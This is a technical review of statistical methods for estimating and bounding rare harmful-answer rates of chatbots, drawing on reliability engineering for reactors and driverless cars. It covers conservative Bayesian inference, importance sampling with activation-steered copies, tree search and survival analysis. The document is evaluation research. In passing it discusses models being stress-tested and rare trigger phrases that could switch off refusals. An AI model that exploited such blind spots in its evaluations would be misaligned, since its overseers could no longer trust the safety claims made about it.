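The comparison also has to be fair. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* contrasts the Waymo study with two public sources that people might use to rank companies. California's disengagement reports record interventions during test drives, but each company chooses its own routes and conditions. The federal crash reports omit the distance driven, and several may describe the same crash. Kusano and colleagues had the mileage, so they could calculate rates and compare them with human benchmarks. Their results apply to the places, roads and conditions that the comparison matched. Because Waymo supplied the mileage and has an interest in the result, the paper recommends independent replication where feasible.

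Public reports of harmful chatbot answers have the same weakness as the crash reports. If one model has ten reports and another has two, nobody can tell which is safer without knowing how many conversations each has had, what they were about and how many harmful answers went unreported.

### What engineers add when testing runs out

Littlewood and Strigini recommend keeping safety-critical designs simple and changing them as little as possible between versions. Language models allow little of either, because their behaviour depends on billions of parameters and further training can change all of them. Developers can still simplify the system around the model, for instance by letting an agent read a database but not write to it.

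Mechanical engineers can also test a part under more stress than it will meet in use, since a beam that holds ten tonnes will hold five. Littlewood and Strigini explain that software has no such margin because it fails on particular combinations of events, not under excessive load. The same seems true of language models. A model that withstands an expert attacker might still give a harmful answer to an amateur who happens on an unusual wording.

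Redundancy can reduce the testing needed if one part is simple enough. *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes a system with two channels. A complex channel does the normal work, and a very simple one brings the system to a safe state if the complex one fails. Suppose the complex channel fails on one demand in 1,000, and the simple one has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing any fault. The probability that both fail is then at most one in a million. The chapter adds a 1 in 100,000 chance that a common cause, such as a misunderstood requirement, defeats both channels, for a total of 1.1 in 100,000.

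Demonstrating that figure by testing the whole system would take about 270,000 demands without a failure, but testing the complex channel alone takes only about 3,000. This reduction depends on the estimate for the simple channel, which an assessor makes by judging its design and the proofs behind it. Most of the total comes from the common cause, so improving either channel would hardly reduce it.

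This arrangement requires a safe state, such as a reactor shutting down or a chatbot refusing to answer, and a reliable way to tell when to enter it. Recognising a harmful answer may be as hard as avoiding one, so a filter for harmful answers is likely to be another complex model. A simple channel is more practical for agents. For example, a few lines of code can block every payment above a set limit, whatever the agent's reasons for making it.

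Daniels and Tudor put more trust in formal methods, which use mathematical proof to check software against its specification. They report a trial on car software in which a proof-based tool from Tudor's company found all 48 planted errors and one more. Human reviewers and a rival tool also found all 48 but took longer, so the trial is better evidence that proof saves time than that it makes software more reliable. Littlewood and Strigini add that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, which may differ from the real world. Nobody has a formal description of what counts as a harmful answer from a language model, but developers can use proof on the ordinary code around the model, such as the software that keeps an agent off the internet.

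Engineers who can't show that a system meets a requirement can limit its use so that a weaker requirement is enough. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidance under which plant designers could never assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. To meet a stricter target, a plant needs separate protection. Driverless cars have an *operational design domain*, the roads, weather and traffic in which they are meant to drive. Such a boundary is harder to draw for a language model, which accepts text on any subject. Developers can restrict who uses the model and which tools it controls, but instructing it to stay within its limits works only as reliably as it follows instructions.

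Developers can also release a system in stages. Under Littlewood and Strigini's near-ignorance assumption, a stage that adds a tenth to the existing failure-free record has a 91% chance of passing without a failure. Seven such stages nearly double the record, and the chance of passing all of them is again about one half. Staged release therefore leaves the chance of failure over the same amount of use unchanged, but it limits how many people the first failure affects and gives the developer a chance to stop.

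A popular language model can build up a long record within days, much faster than an aircraft can. But each new version starts a new record, and a developer who has published a model's weights can't withdraw the copies if a later stage goes badly.

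## How much can prior knowledge add to test results?

A new version of a chatbot has no record of its own, but its developer knows how the previous version behaved and what changed in training. Bayesian statistics can combine such knowledge with test results. An assessor writes down a *prior distribution*, which divides a total probability of 1 among all possible event rates. After $n$ trials without an event, Bayes' theorem reweights each rate $p$ by the probability that it would have produced that result:

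$$\text{posterior}(p) \propto (1-p)^n \times \text{prior}(p).$$

Unlike a confidence bound, the result is a direct statement about the chatbot, such as a 95% probability that its rate is below some limit. That probability holds only for someone who accepts the prior.

### Priors for an assessor who knows nothing

The *uniform prior* treats every rate between 0 and 100% as equally plausible. After 520 harmless answers, it gives a 95% upper limit of 0.57%. This matches the classical bound to two decimal places, because the limit under this prior equals the classical bound for 521 harmless answers instead of 520.

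*Jeffreys' prior* has a density proportional to $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so it gives more weight to rates near 0 and 100%. Statisticians like it because it leads to the same conclusions whether they work with rates or with odds. It gives an upper limit of 0.37%. The same kind of change in the prior raised Littlewood and Strigini's chance of lasting as long again from 50% to 71%.

The two priors disagree most about low rates. Before the test, the probability that the chatbot's rate is below 0.1% is 0.1% under the uniform prior and 2% under Jeffreys'. After the test, it is 41% under the uniform prior and 69% under Jeffreys'. 520 trials can hardly distinguish between rates this low, so their plausibility relative to each other is almost exactly the same as before the test. More data would bring the two priors' results closer together.

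An optimistic prior can therefore produce almost any conclusion. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) uses several priors in its example of a nuclear protection system. One is equivalent to starting from the uniform prior and then seeing 9,999 clean trials. An assessor who used it for the chatbot would report an upper limit of 0.030% before the test and 0.028% after it, because nearly all of the apparent evidence would come from those hypothetical trials.

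### Stating only what can be defended

Few people can defend a probability for every possible rate, but an assessor may be able to defend a single statement, such as "I am 90% confident that the rate is below 0.1%". Infinitely many priors are consistent with that statement, and *conservative Bayesian inference* uses the one that gives the most pessimistic answer to the question.

Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, introduced the method. Suppose the assessor has confidence $1-x$ that the rate is no higher than $y$. The probability that the next trial produces an event is the average rate under the prior. To make it as high as possible, put the whole of the $1-x$ at the rate $y$, the highest it allows, and the remaining $x$ at a rate of 100%. The average is then

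$$(1-x)\,y + x = x + y - xy.$$

If an assessor is 90% confident that the rate of harmful answers is at most 0.1%, the worst-case probability of a harmful answer is 10.1%. Almost all of that comes from the 10% chance that the rate is higher, because the worst-case calculation assumes that every answer would then be harmful.

Bishop and colleagues wanted to check a kind of argument they had met in the licensing of Sizewell B. The original requirement for the nuclear plant's software was no more than one failure in 10,000 demands, but experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported this. Some of the discussion seemed to run as follows: we are reasonably confident in one in 10,000, so if we claim only one in 1,000, we can treat that figure as true. The formula shows how much confidence this takes. For a failure probability of 0.001 from a belief about 0.0001,

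$$x = \frac{0.001-0.0001}{1-0.0001} \approx 0.0009,$$

so the experts would have needed to be 99.91% confident in the stronger claim. Starting from a much stronger claim doesn't help if the doubt stays the same. Someone who is 99% confident in one failure in 100,000 can guarantee only about one in 100.

### What clean tests do to the worst case

A single harmless answer rules out a rate of 100%, so the worst prior has to change. Bishop and colleagues prove that it still has only two points, with $1-x$ at $y$ and $x$ at some higher rate $z$. After $n$ clean trials, the probability that the next one produces an event is

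$$\frac{(1-x)(1-y)^n\,y + x(1-z)^n\,z}{(1-x)(1-y)^n + x(1-z)^n},$$

and the worst $z$ is the one that makes this largest. If $z$ is very high, the system would probably have failed the test. If it is close to $y$, the doubt does little harm. For the chatbot with 520 harmless answers, the worst $z$ is about 0.3%, a rate that has a 21% chance of passing.

| Harmless answers | Worst-case probability that the next answer is harmful |
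|---|---|
| 0 | 10.1% |
| 10 | 0.47% |
| 100 | 0.14% |
| 520 | 0.11% |

Most of the improvement comes from the first few trials, which eliminate the most extreme possibilities. In a similar example from Bishop and colleagues, an assessor who is 99% confident that the failure rate is at most 0.05% can guarantee only that it is at most 1.05% before testing. After 50 demands without a failure, that bound falls to 0.057%.

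However long the test continues, the chatbot's figure never falls below 0.1%. The assessor said the rate was probably below 0.1% but not how far below, so the worst prior puts it at exactly 0.1%. Bishop and colleagues admit this is too conservative, since most experts would expect a long enough clean record to support any claim. An assessor could add a second statement about a lower rate, but people are poor at judging such small probabilities.

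### If the system might have no fault at all

Some assessors may be able to defend a probability that the rate is exactly zero. Suppose the 90% splits into a 50% chance that the chatbot never gives a harmful answer and a 40% chance that its rate is above zero but no higher than 0.1%. After 520 harmless answers, the worst-case probability that the next one is harmful is then 0.04%, compared with 0.11% without the split. After 5,000, it is about 0.005%, well below the 0.1% floor that applied without the split.

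The 2011 paper's formula is too optimistic for a test of 5,000 trials. It gives about 0.0007% because it leaves the 40% at a failure rate of 0.1%, which the test would almost certainly have exposed. A worse prior moves the 40% down to a rate of about 0.025%, and a system with that rate has a 29% chance of passing the test.

The clean test is also weak evidence that the chatbot has no fault. The worst prior for that question gives an imperfect chatbot a harmful-answer rate barely above zero, too low for any feasible test to detect. Under that prior, the 520 harmless answers raise the probability that the chatbot is faultless only from 50% to 52%.

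A probability of perfection is easiest to defend for simple software. The doctoral thesis *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-Based Systems* (Zhao, 2016) develops conservative arguments for it from failure-free tests, the development process and formal proof. An assessor might use them for code that enforces a simple limit on an agent's payments. They are a poor fit for a language model, because its words are sampled at random and even very unlikely ones usually have a nonzero probability.

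### Fewer miles for a confident assessor

The savings in testing can be large. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, return to the 275 million miles without a death that a driverless fleet needs to match human drivers with 95% confidence. They suppose that engineers aim for a death rate $y$ a hundred times lower than the human rate $b$, and that an assessor has confidence $1-x$ that they achieved it. For a claim that the rate is no higher than $b$, the worst prior puts the remaining doubt just above $b$. After $n$ miles without a death, the assessor's confidence in the claim is at least

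$$\frac{(1-x)(1-y)^n}{(1-x)(1-y)^n + x(1-b)^n}.$$

An assessor who starts 90% confident in the engineers' goal needs only 69 million miles. One who starts 10% confident needs 476 million, far more than the classical method requires. The two methods require about the same distance when the assessor starts 50% confident. At 95%, the formula requires no miles, because the assessor already has the confidence the test was supposed to provide.

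The same formula gives these limits for the chatbot:

| What the assessor assumes before the test | 95% upper limit after 520 harmless answers |
|---|---|
| No prior (classical bound) | 0.57% |
| Uniform prior | 0.57% |
| Jeffreys' prior | 0.37% |
| 90% confident that the rate is at most 0.1% | 0.24% |
| 50% confident that the rate is at most 0.1% | 0.66% |
| 10% confident that the rate is at most 0.1% | 1.08% |

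An assessor who is already 90% confident that the chatbot's rate is below 0.01% needs about 830 clean trials to show that it is below 0.1%, compared with 2,995 under the classical method. A developer could easily run either test, so the prior saves money here but isn't needed to make the test feasible.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that 90% confidence in a car could come from simpler safety subsystems that can bring it to a stop, which engineers can verify by conventional means. They don't expect engineers to prove that the machine-learning system at the car's core is correct.

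### When the trials may be correlated

All these calculations assume independent trials. Salako and Zhao considered an assessor who isn't sure of that, using a model in which the outcome of each trial can depend on the one before. With perfect positive correlation, every trial in a run has the same outcome, so a system with a 1% event rate has a 99% chance of showing no events, whether the test has ten trials or a million.

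Suppose the assessor of the chatbot is 90% confident that its rate is at most 0.1%, and gives positive correlation a probability $c$. The worst prior assigns that correlation to a chatbot with a rate just above the claimed limit $b$. The assessor's confidence in the claim is then at least

$$\frac{(1-x)(1-y)^n}{(1-x)(1-y)^n + (x-c)(1-b)^n + c\,(1-b)}.$$

The table gives this confidence for the claim that the rate is at most 1%.

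| Harmless answers | Assessor certain of independence | 5% probability of positive correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 100 | 95.7% | 92.3% |
| 520 | 99.9% | 91.5% |
| 1,000 | >99.9% | 87.0% |
| 3,000 | >99.9% | 47.5% |

With the doubt included, confidence peaks at about 93% after about 220 trials, then falls. A chatbot with independent trials and a rate of 0.1% has only a 5% chance of giving 3,000 harmless answers in a row, while one with perfectly correlated trials and a rate of 1% has a 99% chance. A very long clean record therefore becomes evidence for the worse chatbot. Salako and Zhao prove that, in the worst case, confidence eventually falls to zero for any prior that spreads belief smoothly over the possible rates, as long as the assessor allows some chance of positive correlation.

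A bad system can pass every test, no matter how many are run, if the test cases are all easy or the judge that checks its outputs misses every failure. More trials of the same kind can't rule this out. A positive control might, because running the same prompts and judge on a model known to be unsafe would show whether they expose it.

The upper limit depends heavily on how much the assessor doubts that the answers are independent. After the 520 harmless answers, the chatbot's 95% upper limit is 0.24% if the assessor is certain of independence and 0.44% with a 2% probability of positive correlation. At 3% the limit jumps to 6.2%, and at 5% to 44%. A companion paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022), reports a similar jump after 100,000 tests without a failure, where a doubt of only 0.35% raises the 99% upper limit from 0.0047% to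 10%.

Assuming independence is sometimes harmless. In short tests, the two calculations nearly agree. Negative correlation, in which failures and successes tend to alternate, hardly affects the result of a clean test, because such a system would probably have failed at least once during the test. The assumption also does less harm if the system might be perfect. If the assessor were 90% confident that the failure rate was exactly zero, the chatbot's figures would rise steadily instead of falling, though with a 5% doubt about correlation they would level off at 94.8%, just short of 95%.

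A few isolated failures can also help, because a record with both successes and failures rules out the possibility that every outcome in a run had to be the same. Salako and Zhao show that confidence can then grow towards certainty as further successes accumulate, although each failure greatly increases the number of trials needed.

Their model links each trial only to the one before it, so it doesn't describe a benchmark with ten rewordings of one request scattered through it. An evaluator would need a model that groups prompts into families, as the design effect does.

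### The cost of saying less

*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, November 2025) gives a general solution for independent trials. The assessor can divide the possible rates into any number of ranges and assign a probability to each. The solution then gives the worst-case probability that the next $m$ trials will all succeed, even when the test recorded some failures.

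They use it to measure how much a full prior adds to a partial one. Under the uniform prior, 4,602 clean trials are enough for a 99% chance that the next 46 will succeed. The requirement rises to 46,861 if the assessor states only how much of the uniform prior's probability lies at failure rates below one in a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000, and above one in 10,000. The top range holds 99.99% of the probability, and the worst case puts all of that at a failure rate of about one in 4,200. That rate is low enough for a system to pass a long test but high enough to make a failure in the next 46 trials a concern. If one trial fails, the required totals are about 9,200 trials for the uniform prior and 52,300 for the partial one.

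Failures are also a problem for an assessor who makes only one prior statement, such as 90% confidence that the chatbot's rate of harmful answers is at most 0.1%. In the worst case, one harmful answer makes that confidence worthless, because the worst prior puts the whole 90% at a rate of zero, which the answer rules out. To keep any of that confidence, the assessor must also be able to say that the rate is not too close to zero. Zhao and colleagues do this for cars by assuming that no vehicle can have a death rate below one in $10^{15}$ miles, because tyres and engines sometimes fail.

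The data also need enough detail. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied records that show when a car's software failed but not whether the failure was a missed danger or a false alarm. They found that such records can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously. A chatbot's log would have the same defect if it counted harmful answers and needless refusals together.

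### What could justify a prior for an AI model?

These studies apply conservative Bayesian inference to reactors, vehicles and other safety-critical systems, but none to a language model. The mathematics would carry over easily, but a developer lacks a good reason to be 90% confident before the test. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) points out that machine learning rules out most of the established ways of gaining assurance, which makes test results more important. Machine learning also removes much of the evidence that engineers would normally use for a prior.

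Earlier versions of a system are the most obvious source of prior knowledge. Suppose the previous chatbot gave no harmful answers in 10,000 randomly chosen trials. Under the uniform prior, there is a 95% probability that its rate of harmful answers was below 0.03%. If the assessor is 80% confident that the new version is no worse, then the probability that the new version's rate is below 0.03% is at least 75%, because the chance that either belief is wrong is at most 5% plus 20%. Combining this with 520 harmless answers from the new version gives an upper limit of 0.38%, compared with 0.57% from the new test alone. The 10,000 old trials lower the limit by less than a few hundred more trials of the new version would, because most of the remaining doubt is about whether the update made the chatbot worse.

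That 80% needs its own evidence. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) is stricter and requires testing on the same version of the software that the claim is about. OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4 support a position between these two, since the previous model's rates predicted as well overall as simulation did, and worse mainly where behaviour had changed substantially.

A developer could also cite similar models or its training method as prior evidence. Zhao's thesis treats the record of previous similar systems as evidence about the process that produced them. For language models, someone would have to decide which models count as similar and know how those models behaved in use. Bishop and colleagues warn that experts often underestimate the uncertainty when they judge software by the quality of its development. An assessor must also avoid counting evidence twice. If the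 developer is confident in the training method because the model did well on these 520 prompts, that confidence can't serve as a prior for the same test.

Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, might eventually provide some of the assurance that proof provides for simple software. Suppose researchers find a mechanism in the chatbot that detects harmful requests and triggers a refusal. To turn this finding into a likelihood ratio, they would have to test many models and measure how much more common the mechanism is in safe models than in unsafe ones.

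For now, the strongest case for a prior is probably the one Zhao and colleagues make for cars, which rests on simple safeguards outside the model. A developer might reasonably be 90% confident that a spending limit in ordinary code will stop an agent from emptying a bank account, but the same confidence that the agent will never try to empty it would be much harder to defend.

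## Can failures too rare to observe be estimated?

A chatbot that gives a harmful answer once in a million trials has a 99% chance of passing a test of 10,000 trials. If people use it 100 million times a day, it gives about 100 harmful answers a day. Ruling out that rate by counting takes about three million trials without a harmful answer. An ordinary evaluation budget runs out well before that, so benchmarks provide little evidence about failure rates this low.

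A language model writes one token at a time, computing a probability for every possible next token and drawing one at random. Counting harmful answers ignores these probabilities, but anyone who can read them can multiply the probabilities of an answer's tokens to find how likely that answer is, even if the model has never given it in a test. Several recent methods use this to study failure rates too low to measure by counting. Some produce a bound, as the rule of three does, while others produce a forecast, which may be accurate but has no stated limit on how often it is wrong.

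### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from a prompt's *elicitation probability*, the chance that one answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Two prompts can both draw harmless answers in a test even if their elicitation probabilities are one in 100 and one in a billion. Much of the risk once a model is in use often comes from the few prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities, so the method forecasts how high these will get as the number of prompts grows.

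Suppose an evaluator calculates the elicitation probability of each of the chatbot's 520 prompts. The tenth-highest is one in a million ($10^{-6}$) and the highest is one in 10,000 ($10^{-4}$). The method converts each probability $p$ into a score,

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p),$$

and assumes that the highest score rises by a fixed amount whenever the number of prompts grows tenfold. In this example, the exponent then shrinks by a third at each step, from 6 to 4 to 2.7 to 1.8. The riskiest of 5,200 prompts should have an elicitation probability of about 0.2%, and the riskiest of 52,000 about 1.7%.

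The assumption comes from extreme value theory. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three patterns, whatever the rest of the distribution looks like. In one of them, the Gumbel pattern, the share of prompts above a given score satisfies

$$\ln P(\text{score} > \psi) \approx a\psi + b,$$

where $a$ is negative. Jones and colleagues fit this straight line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. The theory doesn't guarantee that the Gumbel pattern is the right one, or that the top ten of a few hundred prompts are far enough into the tail for the line to be straight.

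The test of the forecasts used 100,000 model-written prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each prompt, it measured the probability that several Claude models would reply with one particular sentence of instructions. Each forecast used a sample of 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the highest such probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores was too low 72% of the time.

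The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude. If that average covers the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Using a fixed sentence also leaves out all other wordings of the same instructions. A smaller test counted any answer containing a key term. Its forecasts of whether any prompt's elicitation probability would exceed 50% were right 75% of the time.

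The method can miss a danger that works differently from the ones in the sample, such as a rare phrase that switches off the chatbot's refusals. If none of the test prompts contains the phrase, the line is fitted only to ordinary prompts. The method also assumes that test prompts and real ones come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts across at most three orders of magnitude, but forecasting from 1,000 prompts to a billion uses spans six. They leave uncertainty estimates to future work.

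### Sampling from a more dangerous copy

*Importance sampling* makes a rare event common and then corrects for having done so. Suppose that, for one prompt, the chatbot begins its answer with "Sure" once in 1,000 attempts, and a tenth of those answers are harmful. Its event rate for this prompt is one in 10,000. The evaluator builds a copy that begins with "Sure" half the time but continues in the same way. Of 1,000 answers from the copy, about 50 are harmful. Each was 500 times as likely to come from the copy as from the chatbot, so it counts as 1/500 of an event:

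$$\frac{50}{1000} \times \frac{0.001}{0.5} = 0.0001.$$

The standard error is about 14% of the estimate. Sampling from the chatbot itself would take about 526,000 answers to reach the same precision.

In general, let $f(x)$ be the probability that the chatbot gives answer $x$, and $g(x)$ the probability that the copy does. Let $h(x)$ be 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if not. After $k$ answers from the copy, the estimate is

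$$\hat p = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{f(x_i)}{g(x_i)}\,h(x_i).$$

This is correct on average as long as the copy can produce every harmful answer that the chatbot can, but a single estimate may be far off. Suppose the chatbot also gives harmful answers in the form of a story, 90 times in 100,000, while the copy does so only once in 100,000. The true rate is now 0.1%. In 99% of tests, the copy writes no such story in 1,000 answers, and the evaluator reports about 0.01% with a small standard error. In nearly all the other tests, it writes one, which counts as 90 events and raises the estimate to about 9%. These errors cancel over many tests, but an evaluator usually runs only one.

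Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, build the copy by *activation steering*. They measure how a model's internal activity differs between harmful and harmless examples, then add that difference to its activity as it generates text. To keep the copy close to the original, they can blend the two models' token probabilities or switch to the original after the first few tokens.

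Angell and colleagues tried this with 313 harmful requests and five safety-trained models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Importance sampling with 1,000 answers per request produced rates that mostly agreed with those from 10,000 direct samples. Across their experiments, they report needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples than with direct sampling.

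The comparison leaves out requests that drew no harmful answer in 10,000 direct samples, so nobody has checked the lowest estimates. One request to Phi-4 had an estimate of 5 in a trillion, but the riskiest of 25 ordinary rewordings had an estimate of 0.15%, 300 million times higher. Direct sampling confirmed that the rewordings with the highest estimates produce harmful answers sooner, so wording clearly matters. But some of the gap could come from harmful answers that the steered copy missed, as in the story example. For Qwen2.5-7B, the estimate for the same request was exactly zero, which leaves the evaluator with another zero-event result.

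Angell and colleagues also used their estimates for 30% of the rewordings to predict the highest rates in the other 70%, and this worked well. But they split the rewordings at random, so nearly every original request has wordings in both groups. The result is therefore weak evidence about entirely new requests.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues later tested importance sampling on much rarer events in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026). They train the copy by changing the model's weights. They tested more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, whose true probabilities they could establish independently. For events below one in ten million on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, they needed only 128 samples per estimate after training. In 95% of repeated runs, the error stayed within an average of 1.2 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 16. The events had to be simple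 enough to verify, such as whether particular tokens appear, so the results don't show that the method finds every form of a harmful answer. Yang and colleagues also warn that stable importance weights on the observed answers don't establish that the copy covers the others.

### Adding up the harmful answers

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, search for harmful answers instead of sampling them. All the possible answers to a prompt form a tree, in which each branch is a possible next token with a known probability. The search follows the branches that seem most likely to lead to harm. When the text so far already counts as harmful, it stops there and adds the probability of that path to a running total. Every continuation counts as harmful too, and no answer is counted twice, so the total can't exceed the event rate:

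$$\sum_{\text{harmful paths found}} P(\text{path}) \le p.$$

If a chatbot has a 1% chance of starting its response with a certain word, and then a 2% chance of continuing with harmful instructions, it gives harmful instructions at least 0.02% of the time, because other possible responses can only add to that rate.

This lower bound is certain, while a 95% confidence bound has a 5% chance of being wrong. A poor search lowers the bound but does not make it false. The bound applies only to one model, prompt, set of sampling settings, maximum length and classifier, and the classifier's definition of harm may differ from other people's. In several of the experiments, the classifier was a list of three terms. For a question about hacking a neighbour's Wi-Fi, any answer that named one of three software packages counted as harmful. One answer that the search found warned that hacking is illegal and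 then listed packages for "network-related tasks".

For a question about explosives, a search with a budget of 1,000 tokens gave a lower bound of about 4 in 10 million on the probability that Llama 3.2 3B gives a harmful answer. Direct sampling with the same budget found no harmful answers, and its 95% Clopper–Pearson interval ran from 0 to 5.2%, which corresponds to only about 69 answers. For Phi-4 and a similar question, the lower bound was 3 in 100 trillion. A system with exactly that rate, answering the question 100 million times a day, would give a harmful answer about once in 900 years. The true rate could be far higher, because the search gives only a lower bound.

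A lower bound can refute a safety claim but can't support one. The Llama result refutes any claim that the rate for that prompt is below one in ten million. In principle, the same tree search could also give an upper bound, by adding up the probabilities of complete harmless answers and subtracting the total from 1. To show a rate below one in a million, it would have to find harmless answers that make up more than 99.9999% of the probability, and there are far too many of these to list when answers are of ordinary length.

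### How many tries until the first harmful answer?

An evaluator can also ask how many times someone would have to send a prompt before getting a harmful answer. If the tries are independent and each has a one in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, there is a 90% chance that the first 1,053 answers are all harmless. For independent tries, a lower limit on the number of tries is equivalent to an upper limit on the rate of harmful answers.

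Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, treat this as a problem in survival analysis, the statistics of how long patients live or machines last. Many patients are still alive when a medical study ends, and many prompts have drawn no harmful answer when the sampling budget runs out. The method has three steps:

1. Train a model to predict, from the text of a prompt, how many tries it will take to get a harmful answer.
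2. Take a fresh set of prompts and decide, before sampling any answers, which ones to test and how many times. A prompt with a one-in-five chance of selection counts five times if selected.
3. Adjust the predictions so that, by this weighted count, at most 10% of prompts give a harmful answer sooner than predicted.

The result is a limit $L(X)$ for any new prompt $X$. If $T$ is the number of the try that gives the first harmful answer, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the data used for calibration,

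$$P(T \ge L(X)) \ge 0.9 - \sqrt{\frac{2\gamma^2+5}{m}\ln\frac{1}{\delta}},$$

where $m$ is the number of calibration prompts and $\gamma$ is the largest weight. With 20,000 prompts and $\delta = 5\%$, the guaranteed share is about 87% if every weight is 1, but only 72% if the largest is 10.

This holds even if the prediction model is poor or successive answers to the same prompt depend on each other. But the prompts must be independent draws from the same distribution as future prompts, and evaluators must not change the number of tries after seeing answers.

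Davidov and colleagues tested the method by having Llama 3.2 1B complete 99,442 half-sentences, about 30 million completions in all, while another model judged whether each completion was toxic. The method stayed close to the 90% target at every budget they tried, while a simpler way of allocating the budget failed at small budgets. All the method's limits were below 2,400 tries. If tries are independent, a 90% chance of 2,400 harmless answers in a row corresponds to a failure rate of one in 23,000, so the experiment didn't come close to testing rates of one in a million.

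The guarantee also holds only on average over prompts. Suppose 95% of prompts never draw a harmful answer and the other 5% always do within ten tries. A limit of 1,000 tries for every prompt would be correct for 95% of prompts but wrong for every dangerous one. Davidov and colleagues warn against assuming that the 90% still holds for prompts selected for their especially high limits. A developer therefore can't use the guarantee to exempt those prompts from further safety checks.

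### What justifies the extrapolation?

Engineers extrapolate too, but they often have a physical law to rely on. In *accelerated life testing*, a manufacturer runs a part under harsher conditions than it will meet in use, so that it wears out sooner. For chemical wear in electronics, the usual rule is the Arrhenius equation, under which heat speeds up ageing by a factor of

$$A = \exp\left[\frac{E}{k}\left(\frac{1}{T_{\text{use}}}-\frac{1}{T_{\text{test}}}\right)\right].$$

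Here $E$ is the energy needed to start the reaction, $k$ is Boltzmann's constant and the temperatures are in kelvin. If $E$ is 0.7 electronvolts, a part meant for 55 °C ages about 78 times as fast at 125 °C, so a 1,000-hour test is equivalent to nearly nine years at 55 °C. If $E is 0.5, the factor is 22 and the test is equivalent to two and a half years. An error in $E$ can therefore make the extrapolation badly wrong, and the extrapolation doesn't cover faults that heat doesn't affect. But engineers can measure $E$ for a known kind of wear and have physical reasons to expect the equation to hold between the two temperatures.

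Steering a chatbot or attacking it with clever prompts makes harmful answers more common, but nobody has a comparable law for converting the rate under such pressure into the rate in ordinary use. Importance sampling doesn't need such a law because it uses exact token probabilities, whereas engineers rarely have exact probabilities for storms or earthquakes. But importance sampling lacks a theory of where the harmful answers are, so the evaluator can't tell whether the copy has missed some.

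In rare-event simulation, engineers often get that guidance from a measure of severity. *Subset simulation*, a method from structural reliability, reaches a rare event through a series of more common ones. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used it to estimate how often language models write excessively long answers. They send 1,000 random prompts, keep the 100 with the longest answers, and make small changes to those to generate 900 more, rejecting any change that brings the answer below the current length threshold. After each round they raise the threshold so that a tenth of the prompts pass it. If an answer reaches the target length after three such thresholds, the estimated probability is

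$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 \times (\text{share of the last group that reaches the target}).$$

The estimated probability that Claude Sonnet 4.6 would give an answer of at least 6,000 tokens was 0.023%, using thresholds that rose from 492 to 1,022 to 2,243. The estimate required 3,700 prompts. Direct sampling with that many prompts would have found about one such answer. In four comparisons on more common events, the average estimates fell within the 95% intervals from direct sampling. Eshra and colleagues do not claim that the method is accurate for much rarer events. The prompts were strings of tokens drawn with the help of a small language model, and replacing that model changed some estimates by up to two orders of magnitude.

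The method works because length has intermediate values that lead towards the target, which many harmful events lack. Yang and colleagues give the example of an agent that deletes important data. An observer can tell whether the deletion happened but has no natural measure of how close the agent came to it. Yang and colleagues suggest guiding the search by a necessary step, such as issuing a delete command. If the evaluator overlooks another way to delete the data, the search may miss it too.

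### Which results can support a safety claim?

To replace the classical bound, a method must put an upper limit on the event rate and state how often that limit will be wrong. Importance sampling can easily provide a lower limit with a known error rate. Its estimates are never negative and are correct on average, so an estimate can exceed 20 times the true rate in at most 5% of tests. Dividing the estimate by 20 therefore gives a 95% lower bound, which is 5 in a million in the "Sure" example.

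An upper bound is harder, because a harmful answer that the copy almost never gives could count as a huge number of events. The evaluator can limit this by drawing a tenth of the answers from the original chatbot, so that no answer counts as more than ten events. But harmful answers that the copy never gives could make up 3% of the chatbot's output and still have a 5% chance of not appearing in a sample of 1,000. Counting gives the same 3% upper bound using only the 100 or so answers from the original chatbot. Importance sampling therefore doesn't improve on counting here unless the evaluator can justify an assumption about what the copy covers.

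| Method | What it gives | Can it replace the classical upper bound? |
|---|---|---|
| Tail extrapolation (Jones and colleagues) | A forecast for the riskiest prompts | No |
| Importance sampling (Angell and colleagues, Yang and colleagues) | An estimate, from which a valid lower bound follows | Only with an assumption about what the copy covers |
| Subset simulation (Eshra and colleagues) | An estimate for events with a severity score | No |
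| Tree search (Nazeri and colleagues) | A certain lower bound for one prompt | No |
| Time to first harmful answer (Davidov and colleagues) | A valid limit on tries, averaged over prompts | Only for claims about the number of tries |

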